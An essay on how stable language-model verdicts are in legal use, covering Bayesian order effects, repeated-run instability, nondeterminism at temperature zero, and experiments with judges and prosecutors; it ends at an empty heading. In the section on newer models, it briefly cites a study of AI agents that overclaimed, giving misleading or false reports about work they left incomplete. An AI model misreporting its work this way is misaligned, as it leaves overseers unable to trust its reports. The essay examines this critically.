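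For related evidence, the second likelihood ratio must be conditional on the first item. If B is the second item,

final odds = prior odds × [P(A | G) / P(A | I)] × [P(B | G, A) / P(B | I, A)]

Suppose the evidence in the burglary is carpet fibres on the defendant's coat that match carpet in the house, and proof that he had visited the house as a guest the week before. The probabilities are again invented.

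| Evidence | If guilty | If innocent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres, alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Visit, alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Visit, given the fibres | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| Fibres, given the visit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Both together | 0.12 | 0.03 | 4 |

On its own, the visit counts slightly against the defendant, since it shows that he knew the house. Once the fibres are in evidence, the visit helps him, because it gives an innocent explanation for them. From prior odds of 1:4, a reader who considers the fibres first moves to 3:1 and then to 1:1, while a reader who considers the visit first moves to 1:2 and then to 1:1. Both end at the same odds because the probability of the two items together does not depend on their order.

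A reader who ignored the connection would multiply 12 by 2 and reach odds of 6:1, about 86%. She would make this mistake in either order, so an order test cannot detect the paediatrician's kind of error.

### Why an interim opinion should change nothing

Now suppose the clerk asks the model for a provisional view after the first document. The answer, J, becomes part of the text, so Bayes' rule applies to it as to anything else in the file. Its likelihood ratio is

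P(J | G, A, B) / P(J | I, A, B)

The model computed J from document A, with some randomness from sampling. Once A is known, the defendant's actual guilt or innocence doesn't affect the probability of J. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so learning J doesn't change the odds of guilt.

The same holds for people. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, imagine a juror who is 65% sure of guilt and has to give a yes-or-no answer halfway through the trial. She might toss a weighted mental coin, but nothing in Bayesian theory requires her to feel more or less sure afterwards. They are a little more cautious than the calculation above: the theory permits a change after a decision, they write, but gives no guide to what the change would be. (They also discuss an account borrowed from quantum probability, in which answering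 does alter the belief, though they don't claim that this makes the alteration rational.)

An opinion can be informative if it comes from someone who saw more than the reader did. A detective who interviewed the defendant may have noticed something that never reached the file, so her view could reasonably count. A model that has read only the first half of the file has no such advantage over a model that has read all of it.

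### Objections to the conditions

#### The timing of evidence can be evidence

A defendant who names an alibi witness on the day of his arrest is more believable than one who first mentions her eight months later, after learning what the prosecution can prove. So it seems the order in which evidence appears should sometimes affect the verdict.

One could account for order effects by adding the order of the evidence to the formula as a further condition, so that the probability of guilt can depend on that order. Wojciechowski and colleagues reject this as a general explanation because it fits any pattern after the event and can't predict whether earlier or later evidence should weigh more.

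The date on which a defendant discloses an alibi affects how much weight it deserves, and the file can record that date like any other fact, for example "the defendant first named this witness on 3 March". An alibi offered at once might have a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the same alibi offered eight months later a ratio of 9/10. In either case, the ratio is the same whether the clerk scans the alibi statement as page 2 or page 40.

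When evidence appears late, the delay may reflect a lawyer's strategy more than the truth of the evidence. Wojciechowski and colleagues point out that prosecutors sometimes hold evidence back as a tactic, and that most countries impose no sanction for selective disclosure.

The objection does mean that whoever designs a test has to keep the dates fixed while moving the documents. A sentence such as "the defence then produced an alibi" implies a time, so moving it may change the evidence as well as the order. If the designer also chooses the order at random, a reader can't infer anything about guilt from it.

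#### The law assigns burdens and stages

The rules of a criminal trial deliberately treat the two sides differently. Waddoups, a federal judge, tells jurors in his *Stock General Jury Instructions (Criminal)* that the government bears the burden of proof and that the defendant need not produce any evidence. The prosecution also usually presents its case first, and the judge may have to decide whether there is enough evidence to continue before the defence has called any witnesses.

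These rules settle how strong the evidence must be, who loses if it falls short, and which evidence counts at each point. None of them allows two different verdicts on the same complete file. A judge who rules at the end of the prosecution's case has less evidence (a smaller E), so her ruling may properly differ from the final one.

Prior odds of 1:4 are hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence and an instruction that the defendant began the trial with no evidence against him. Critics would object to any other figure too, but the result about order doesn't depend on the figure. If both readers of the burglary file started at 1:1,000, they would both finish at 4:1,000.

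#### Courts need not reason as Bayesians

Legal probabilism, the use of probability theory to analyse trials, remains a minority view among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics since Laurence Tribe in 1971 have argued that it is too hard to put a probability on someone's guilt and that the theory misdescribes how courts weigh evidence. Research by the psychologists Pennington and Hastie supports the second objection. They found in 1992 that jurors fit evidence into a story and reach stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence is presented in story order, according to Wojciechowski and colleagues.

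This objection would be serious if the conditions required judges to multiply odds, but they require much less. Courts have reached something close to these conditions without mathematics. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal considered the asylum claim of Francois Mibanga, who said that rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo had tortured him. The adjudicator had decided that he was not credible before considering a medical report on his injuries and a country expert's report. Wilson J called it "axiomatic" that a fact-finder must survey all the relevant evidence before reaching a conclusion.

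Tribunals still apply the rule. In *UI-2025-003793* (2025), the Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) set aside a decision that had rejected a man's account at paragraph 51 before considering his psychiatric reports at paragraphs 56 and 57. The government conceded the error.

Criminal courts have comparable rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) instructs jurors to keep an open mind and not to decide on a verdict until they have finished deliberating. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that jurors should apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt to the final evaluation of guilt, not to separate items of evidence.

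These rules concern when people reach conclusions and don't mention how a file is arranged, but the reasoning behind them applies to that too. If a psychiatric report must have its full weight in the decision, that weight can't depend on whether the judge read it before or after making up her mind. The rules also apply directly to interim opinions. A judge who asks a model for a verdict halfway through the file is asking it to reach a conclusion before considering all the evidence, as the adjudicator in Mibanga's case did.

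The finding about stories is compatible with this. A story follows the order of events, and rearranging the documents doesn't change that order. A reader who understands a chronological file better than a jumbled one may well reach different verdicts on the two, but if she does, she has probably misread the jumbled one. That is a reason to put files in chronological order, but it doesn't make both verdicts acceptable.

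A narrower principle withstands all three objections. If the reader has the whole file, including the dates, and only its arrangement changes, a change in the verdict needs a legal reason, and the neighbour's statement appearing last in the file is not one.

### Random variation and systematic bias

A verdict can change between two submissions because of random variation (scatter between identical runs) or systematic bias (a shift in one direction). As an example of random variation, Bessis and colleagues cite Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who found that the same model sometimes alternated between correct and incorrect reasoning on one problem. A clerk who compares one run in each order can't tell whether random variation or bias changed the verdict.

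Suppose a model rates guilt from 1 to 10. One run in order o gives

rating = m + b(o) + ε

where m is the model's average rating over all orders, b(o) is the shift that comes from this order, and ε is the chance variation of this run, which averages zero. If ε has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n around m + b(o). The term b(o) has no n in it.

Suppose that σ, the standard deviation across runs, is 1.5 points, and that the order of the evidence adds half a point when the incriminating evidence comes last and subtracts half a point when it comes first. On single runs, the random variation will often hide this one-point gap. Averaging 100 runs in each order reduces the standard deviation of each average to 0.15 points, which makes the order bias easier to see but leaves the gap at one point.

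For yes-or-no verdicts, taking the majority of repeated runs can widen the disagreement between orders. Suppose a model answers "guilty" on 60% of runs in one order and 40% in the other. A court that took the majority verdict of 101 runs would get "guilty" about 98% of the time in the first order and about 2% in the second. Anyone who used only one order would see almost perfectly consistent majority verdicts.

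Lowering the temperature does not seem to remove the bias either. Bessis and colleagues ran their main experiment at a temperature of 1 and repeated the baseline version at 0.2. Average guilt ratings for each combination of case, evidence order and rating procedure were highly correlated between the two temperatures, at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. The researchers concluded that random sampling did not cause the biases.

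For GPT-4o that conclusion looks safe, because losing its large order effect would have noticeably lowered the correlation. For GPT-5.2 the correlation is weaker evidence, because differences between the six cases account for most of the variation in that model's ratings. The correlation could be almost as high even if the much smaller order effect had disappeared at 0.2.

### A stable model can still be wrong

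If a model gives opposite verdicts when the same evidence is presented in a different order, and the law allows only one correct verdict, one verdict must be wrong. A tester can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without knowing the right answers. If the verdict flips in a fraction d of cases, the error rate averaged over the two orders is at least d/2, so a model that flips in 20% of cases has an average error rate of at least 10%.

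This is why accuracy requires stability. (Where the law leaves a real choice, as it often does with charging a minor offence, neither answer need be an error. But the defendant's treatment would still depend on how someone scanned the file.)

A stable model can still be wrong. With no flips, the formula gives a minimum error rate of zero, but the actual rate could be anything. A program that printed "guilty" for every input would have perfect run consistency, order invariance and procedural invariance. Adding the defendant's gender or religion would not change its answer either.

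In a published evaluation, Zhang and colleagues gave language models the facts of 11 Chinese criminal judgments, varied the defendant's gender, and measured gender bias as the difference between the conviction rates for men and women. GPT-4 convicted every defendant, so its difference was zero, which the researchers described as perfectly unbiased. Any model that always convicts would get the same score, whether or not the convictions were correct.

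GPT-4 sentenced men to an average of 99.6 months in prison and women to 53.4 months on the same facts. The model was sensitive to gender, but the question about guilt could not detect this. The sample is small and the models are old, but the measure would have the same flaw with new ones.

A stability test therefore needs a second test alongside it, in which the evidence changes and the verdict should change too. If the tester replaces the neighbour's identification with a statement that the burglar was a different man, the model should become less likely to convict. The ChatGPT model that recommended prosecution on minimal evidence in the experiment with police reports might do well on the stability test and badly on the second one.

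### Why small shifts matter near the threshold

Prosecutors and courts turn a degree of belief into a yes-or-no decision, so a shift in a model's rating changes the outcome only if it crosses the threshold for that decision. If a prosecutor charged every case that a model rated 5 or higher, a drop from 9.2 to 8.7 would not affect the decision, but a drop from 5.2 to 4.7 would mean the case was not charged.

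The number of people affected therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how many cases lie close to the line. If a rearrangement lowers every rating by half a point, the outcome changes for exactly the cases rated from 5 up to 5.5. This would change few outcomes in an office whose files are nearly all very strong or very weak, but an office with many borderline files would drop a large share of them because of the scanning order.

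The same evidence also has the largest effect on a probability that starts near 50%. If an order effect multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, as a little extra evidence might, it moves one defendant from 50% to 60%, but another only from 95% to 96.6%. The second shift could still decide a case if the threshold for conviction were 96%.

The ratings in Bessis and colleagues' experiment averaged near the middle of the 1-to-10 scale, although the six cases differed widely and may not all have been close calls. The averages suggest that such order effects could matter more for charging than for conviction, if a prosecutor charges when guilt is more likely than not and a court convicts only when guilt is nearly certain. The burglary file, with its final odds of 1:1, is exactly at that charging threshold, so even the slightest order effect would decide whether the defendant faces a trial.

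## Asking the same question many times

The simplest stability test changes nothing. A tester submits the same text to a model n times, each as a separate run, and counts how often each conclusion comes back. If the commonest conclusion appears c times,

stability = c / n

Suppose 20 runs of one dispute give 14 answers for the first party and 6 for the second. The stability is 14/20, or 70%. With two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50%, and run consistency requires 100%. If the model also answers for the first party 70% of the time in the long run, two clerks who each ask once will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

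The measure and the 14-to-6 example come from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who knew of no earlier work that had tested this on legal questions.

### Five hundred questions that divided judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme started with 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. These courts usually sit in panels of three, so a typical case had two judges on one side and one on the other, with a written opinion for each side. The researchers left out very long decisions, cases that depended on the law of a particular state, and very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points.

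OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It was instructed to make the two sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won. It also changed the names, because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The questions averaged 665 words. Each ended with an instruction for the model being tested to think step by step about which party should prevail, and a follow-up prompt was used to get a clear answer.

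The researchers ran every question 20 times on each of three models, at a temperature of 0 and with the other available settings chosen to minimise randomness. They counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |
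| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28% |

The o1 result comes from a separate, smaller test, because that model was expensive to run and OpenAI had fixed its temperature at 1. The test had only 50 questions, so the margin of error is plus or minus 12 percentage points. Surprisingly, o1 was still probably more stable than GPT-4o, which had the advantage of a temperature of 0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's longer reasoning may lead to steadier conclusions, but they could not check this.

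All three of the main models were unstable on only 24 questions. If the models' instabilities had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 11 or 12, so some questions do seem to be harder for all the models, but most of the instability was specific to individual models. Ten of the 24 questions concerned criminal matters, which roughly matches the share of criminal appeals in these courts, according to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. The models can therefore be unstable on criminal cases, but this doesn't show that they are less stable on criminal law than on other areas.

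A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. None of the analysis was unsound, but the answers gave different weight to the same arguments and interests.

One question came from a challenge to a Colorado law that stopped people from using certain criminal records to find customers. Lawyers had been using the records to write to people charged with traffic and alcohol offences. Under the free speech test for advertising, the restriction must be no more extensive than necessary. GPT-4o's answers split 12 to 8, Claude 3.5's split 11 to 9, and Gemini 1.5's split evenly. Whether an answer upheld the law or struck it down depended on whether it treated the restriction as meeting this test, and a judge who read only one answer would have found nothing to object to.

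These are appellate questions, mostly about law, and the longest is 963 words. A trial judge would ask a model about disputed facts in a much longer file. Of the three models, only Gemini 1.5 was less stable on longer questions, and only slightly, but that pattern may not hold for a 300-page file.

### How many runs are enough

Twenty runs can miss an unstable answer. Let q be the probability that a single run gives the less common answer. The probability that n independent runs never produce it is

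(1 − q)^n

If a model gives the minority answer 5% of the time (q = 0.05), 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it. A tester needs at least 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is about 58.4.

| Probability of the minority answer | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed to catch it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
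| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The shares that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report are therefore minimums. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions on which only one or two of the 20 answers differed. Both models probably had other slightly unstable questions that happened to get 20 matching answers. Claude 3.5 had no such cluster, so its figure is likely to be closer to the true share.

A model that gives the same answer 20 times for a single file could still give a different answer up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

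The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty requests sent within a minute may run under the same conditions on the provider's computers, so spreading them over several days is safer.

To learn how a tool behaves across its caseload, a court can use fewer runs per file. Two runs on each of several hundred files give a fair estimate of how often two clerks would get different answers from the same file. The court will also need that figure as a baseline for every later test. If a model gives different answers on 10% of files when nothing has changed, then a 10% disagreement after someone reorders the exhibits is no evidence of an order effect. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how rewording affects models used as evaluators, recommends comparing results with this kind of baseline.

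### What is known about newer models

Providers have since replaced the models in the table, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the 500 questions on current ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reused a few of the questions but varied the advocates' arguments instead of repeating identical text. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark of judicial tasks, includes 175 items for repeated prompts. In those items, the model judges whether a prepared statement about a case is true or false, which is easier to do consistently than deciding who should win.

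The evidence on newer models therefore comes from related tasks. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) asked a range of models questions about venture-financing documents, repeating each question 20 times. A typical question might be who gets paid first when a company is sold. Each of the ten larger models varied in its answers to between 6 and 29 of about 427 questions, or roughly 1% to 7%. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which should have made them less stable than the models in the legal experiment.

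Newer models may be better, but the questions were also different. Most of Alam's questions had an answer in the text, which the larger models found about 95% of the time, whereas no passage answers the questions from split appeals. Posner's observation that models were completely consistent about which state's law governed a car accident fits this pattern, since a rule settled most of that problem. A model may well answer consistently when a clerk asks for the date of an arrest but not when she asks whether the arrest was lawful.

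Results are more mixed when models have to classify or evaluate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 assess 774 reports in which AI agents had left work incomplete, eight times each. The verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the reports. The disagreements were mostly about whether a report was merely misleading or made an explicit false claim. Criminal law has many similar distinctions, such as between recklessness and intent.

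*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on applying written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. Each model's agreement with itself over three repetitions ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But three repetitions would miss an answer that a model gives 5% of the time in about 86% of cases.

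Averages can hide this instability. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at a temperature of 0, then repeated the exercise unchanged. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. If a model made a court's bail decisions, the overall rate of release could likewise stay steady while the decisions for individual defendants changed between runs.

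The same problem affects a result in *CyberJurors* (2026), a study of simulated juries for online shopping disputes. The study ran 100 cases five times and declared every method stable because Cochran's Q, a statistical test, found no significant difference between the runs. But the test only checks whether the overall success rate changes from run to run, so a program that decided every case by coin toss would usually pass.

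### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more consistent but not always identical, even though the software then always takes the highest-scoring token and should give the same answer to the same text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the verdict flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, so their users can't switch off the sampling.

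The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

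*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics chip's many processors work at once and finish at unpredictable times. When the company's researchers repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

They traced the cause to how providers serve many customers at once. To save time, the provider's software processes requests in batches. It divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service at the time. A prosecutor's request therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic on a busy morning than late at night, although no text passes between users. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same account.

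The differences are tiny, and the highest-scoring token usually stays the same. But when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order. The model then bases every later token on a different text, and the two answers can diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. In the legal experiment, the models wrote a lengthy analysis before they named a winner, so a near-tie early in the analysis could affect the conclusion.

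Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the code so that the number of requests processed together (the batch size) no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical.

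This fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests and the best repeatable version took 42. The fix also has to run on the provider's computers, so a court that rents access to a commercial model can't install it.

Even with this fix, results can vary. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the fix guarantees identical results only while the model, software and chip type stay the same, and providers often use several types of chip. Some models also send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks, called experts, and the other requests in the batch can affect which experts are available.

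Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed makes the draws repeatable, but the arithmetic that produces the scores can still vary. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme fixed the seed for GPT-4o, and it was still unstable on 43% of the questions. Rounding and differences between servers are plausible explanations, but the researchers could not confirm either because the companies keep the details of their systems private.

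### A repeatable answer can still be arbitrary

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a difficult point of child custody by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. If he had instead tossed the coin once, written down the result, and repeated it whenever someone asked about the case, his answer would have been perfectly repeatable, but the parents would have had no better reason to accept it.

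Software that always gives the same answer can hide a near-tie. If the scores at a decisive point give one party a probability of 50.1% and the other 49.9%, a system with a temperature of 0 and no rounding differences will favour the first party every time, just as it would if the probabilities were 99% and 1%. The user can't tell the two situations apart, although in the first a change of one comma might reverse the answer.

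Removing the variation can therefore make a tool look more reliable without improving the reasons for its answers. A tester would learn more from repeated runs at a higher temperature, because nearly tied answers would then each appear in some of the runs.

Repeatability is still useful in court. If a prosecutor says that a model summarised the file in a certain way, the defence could give the model the same file and check. With an unrepeatable system, the defence would have only the prosecutor's copy of the output.

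### When the provider changes the model

That check works only while the same model is available. A defendant's appeal may come up a year or more after the charging decision, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times. The defence could submit the same file and get a different answer without knowing whether the first answer was a fluke or the new model processes the evidence differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme specified the version of each of the three models they used and still warned that they could not guarantee that others could reproduce their results.

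Users may not know which version of a model answered them, because many services accept a general name that points to the newest one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called the decision model Jev by its "latest" name and did not record the version in its main runs. A separate stability test on the same day filled the gap, since it had logged version 1.13.0 for every request. A prosecutor's office is unlikely to have a second record like this.

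Changing the model can also change the individual findings while the overall result stays the same. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for companies whose privacy policies contradict themselves, and repeated the study about six months later with different models. The overall rate of contradictions was stable, but in one of the two collections of policies, only 34 of the 46 companies identified the first time were identified again. The new panel had examined and rejected passages from nine of the missing twelve. The other three dropped out because the researchers had also changed their filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the models.

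A company dropped from that list would be unlikely to complain. But if the list named defendants whom a prosecutor's tool had recommended charging, the nine would have good reason to ask what had changed. To answer them, the prosecutor's office would need a record of the exact text, the settings, the date and the model version. Even with that record, the office could rerun the model only if the provider still offered it.

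### Should a hard question get a split answer?

All 500 questions had divided a panel of federal judges. One could argue that a model is right to answer such a question both ways, since competent lawyers disagree about it. On this view, a model that always chose the same side would be overconfident, and the experiment penalises models for accurately reflecting unsettled law.

If a model's answers to the same question split evenly over 20 runs, that would be useful information for a judge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that people can measure a model's uncertainty and use it to decide when to doubt the model.

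But a person who asks once doesn't see the split, only a single answer with confident reasons. The opposite answer would have sounded just as confident. An honest reply to the Colorado question would have been that the case was close and depended on how strictly one reads "necessary". A majority vote over many runs would also hide how close the case was, unless the tool reported the vote count.

Disagreement between judges is also different from inconsistency in one judge. The dissenter in a 2–1 decision normally has a view of the law that she would apply again next week. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) roughly compares the two using bail decisions. Because a judge would remember a case she had already decided, the study used pairs of similar cases. Two different judges made the same decision only about 50% to 60% of the time, while individual judges matched their own decisions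 at least 60% of the time. Human judges are therefore far from perfectly consistent, although some of the differences may have been justified because the paired cases were not identical.

The models' stability scores were only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.12 to 0.18. If the models' answers split mainly because the law was close, the same questions should have split all of them. Splits therefore depend partly on the question, but more on the particular model.

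A unanimous answer doesn't reliably show that the law is clear, either. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, although judges had disagreed on all 500. Only 52.9% of its answers across all runs agreed with the court's decision. Even if its answers to the 53 unstable questions disagreed with the court as often as possible, Claude must have favoured the losing party all 20 times on at least 185 of the other 447. The courts may have been wrong in some of those cases, and a five-paragraph summary leaves out most of the record. But a judge who got the same answer 20 times would probably have thought the question was easy.

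## How evidence order and early verdicts affect judges and prosecutors

A model whose verdict changes with the order of the evidence may still be more stable than the judge who consults it. Comparing them requires measuring how much judges' and prosecutors' decisions change when only the order changes. Psychologists have run such experiments on legal decisions since at least the 1950s, but mostly with students or other volunteers acting as jurors.

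### Experiments with mock jurors

Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) quotes a 1968 law review article by Lawson, who thought one could predict with reasonable confidence that primacy effects, in which evidence presented first carries more weight, influence jurors. Lawson was particularly concerned about criminal trials, because the prosecution gives both the first opening statement and the last closing argument.

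An experiment by D. C. Pennington in 1982 supported him: participants convicted more often when the witnesses pointing to guilt came first. Later studies mostly found the opposite, a recency effect. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, McKenzie's group asked people in 2002 how confident they were of a defendant's guilt after a strong prosecution case and a weak defence. Average confidence was 0.72 when the defence came last and 0.75 when the prosecution came last. Costabile and Klein found in 2005 that incriminating evidence led to more convictions when it came late in the trial, even if it was inadmissible, perhaps because jurors remembered it better.

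Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers asked for a judgment. Hogarth and Einhorn reviewed the order experiments in 1992 and concluded that people who give a new judgment after every item tend to give later items more weight. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this on 159 online participants, using a case loosely based on Sally Clark's with four pieces of evidence for each side. Participants who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if it came first. Among those who judged only after each set of four, the order made no significant difference.

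The story account of Nancy Pennington (not the Pennington of the 1982 experiment) and Reid Hastie would fit this result. According to this account, jurors prefer a story that covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative. Jurors who wait until the end to judge can arrange events by cause and effect, so which side they heard first should matter little. Jurors have less opportunity to do this if they must give a number after every exhibit.

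This matters in practice because countries end their trials differently. German law gives the defendant the last word, while American federal rules let the prosecution answer the defence's closing argument. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, ran two experiments with 221 and 332 people, who judged an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Both experiments showed a recency effect, meaning that information presented later had more influence, and they recommended the German rule as a protection against false convictions.

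### Judges and prosecutors on six real cases

Wojciechowski and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people with no legal background, all in Poland. The judges had 14 years' experience on average.

The researchers started with 400 files from Polish courts, picked 40, and had a retired prosecutor and a retired defence attorney check whether a summary of each pointed to guilt or innocence. The experiment used six of these summaries, each with one mostly incriminating part and one mostly exonerating part.

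Every participant read all six cases, three with the incriminating part last and three with the exonerating part last. They rated guilt at the end of each case, and in three of the six they also gave an interim rating after the first part. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. The first parts worked as intended, with interim ratings averaging 0.76 after an incriminating part and 0.36 after an exonerating one.

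The final ratings depended on the order of the evidence. They were higher when the incriminating part came last, and a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .001).

| Group | People | Shift on the 0–1 scale | Shift in points on the 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| Prosecutors | 18 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Defence attorneys | 22 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Lay people | 40 | 0.21 | 1.9 |

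If a prosecutor charged every case she rated 5 or higher, her decision in a fair number of borderline cases would therefore depend on which half of the evidence she read last.

The groups did not differ significantly in how much the order of evidence swayed them (p = .073). If the groups were the same, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. This result only weakly supports the idea that judges are as easily swayed as everyone else. Lay people's shift was 1.5 times the judges' and more than twice the defence attorneys', and a larger study might well confirm that training helps.

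The figures for the smaller groups are also imprecise. Eighteen prosecutors each rated six cases, which gives about 54 ratings for each order. Each single case had about as many ratings per order, with standard errors of 0.04 or 0.05, so the prosecutors' 0.12 probably has a margin of roughly plus or minus 0.1. The finding that legal professionals as a whole showed recency is safer than any ranking of the professions.

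#### What was in the cases

The averages conceal large differences between the six cases.

| Defendant and accusation | Incriminating evidence | Exonerating evidence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mateusz S., possessing amphetamine | Police field test was positive and he confessed | Laboratory found a different mixture, not on the list of controlled substances | 0.29 |
| Lucjan L., using a forged building licence | Its number, seals and signature did not match official records | He said the office had issued it to replace a damaged original | 0.21 |
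| Krzysztof B., drunk driving | Police saw him leave his car in a ditch, and he said he had been driving | A friend testified that he himself had driven, and a builder saw him take the wheel | 0.19 |
| Jakub P., selling cannabis to a minor | The buyer named him | The buyer withdrew the accusation | 0.11 |
| Jarosław O., threatening a borrower | The borrower and her partner described the threats | Two other witnesses did not confirm their account | 0.03 |
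| Artur P., stealing a phone with another man | The other man blamed him | The owner's son insisted that one person took the phone | 0.00 |

Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that Mateusz S.'s case produced the largest shift because its two halves flatly contradict each other, so even a slight preference for recent evidence could have a visible effect. The halves of Artur P.'s case were easier to combine because they differed mainly over whether there was one thief or two.

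In Mateusz S.'s case, a laboratory analysis should override a roadside test in either order, so readers who took in both halves had no good reason to disagree about him. But the summary dated the police search and not the laboratory result, so someone who read about the laboratory first might have thought that the positive test and the confession came after its analysis. Some of the 0.29 may therefore be due to confusion about the sequence of events, which dating both reports would have prevented.

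#### Recruitment and reading at home

The study's first author, an attorney, recruited the judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys through his professional network, and the lay people from among his colleagues and acquaintances. No participants were paid. Judges who volunteer for an acquaintance's study may be more careful than other judges, or more obliging, so it is hard to guess which way this would bias the results.

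Participants received the booklets in sealed envelopes and read them wherever they liked. An experimenter collected the envelopes about two weeks later. Nobody could check that a judge had read the halves in the printed order or given the interim rating before turning the page. The researchers reply that the effects would have disappeared if many participants had ignored the instructions. This is mostly convincing, because judges who flicked back and forth would blur the difference between the two orders and make the measured shift smaller than the real one. The researchers also repeated the test with 52 psychology students in a supervised classroom and found recency again (p = .001).

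The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. However, a project summary from NCN, Poland's National Science Centre, lists a planned sample of 40 judges, 40 prosecutors and attorneys and 40 lay people, which matches the final sample exactly. It also includes a predicted interaction involving the way the case descriptions were presented. The researchers therefore seem unlikely to have kept recruiting until a result appeared, although they could still choose among analyses afterwards.

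### What an interim rating does

The second finding concerns the rating that participants gave halfway through some cases. A table with invented numbers shows the pattern.

| Final guilt rating | No interim rating | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating part last | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Exonerating part last | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Gap between the orders | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The evaluation bias is the tendency for stating an early view to move the final view further towards whatever evidence came last. For example, a reader might rate guilt at 0.75 after the incriminating half of the evidence, then lower her rating to 0.40 after the exonerating half. Another reader who sees the same pages in the same order, but isn't asked for an interim rating, might finish at 0.47. When the exonerating half comes first, giving an interim rating makes the final rating higher instead.

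The Polish data showed this pattern (p = .004). The groups again did not differ significantly (p = .072), although the pattern among judges and lay people looked different from the pattern among attorneys and prosecutors.

Courts can't easily avoid interim judgments. A judge may have to rule on detention or on whether evidence is admissible long before the verdict. Engel and colleagues point out that German judges must decide before the trial opens whether the defendant is sufficiently likely to be guilty.

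#### Where the idea came from

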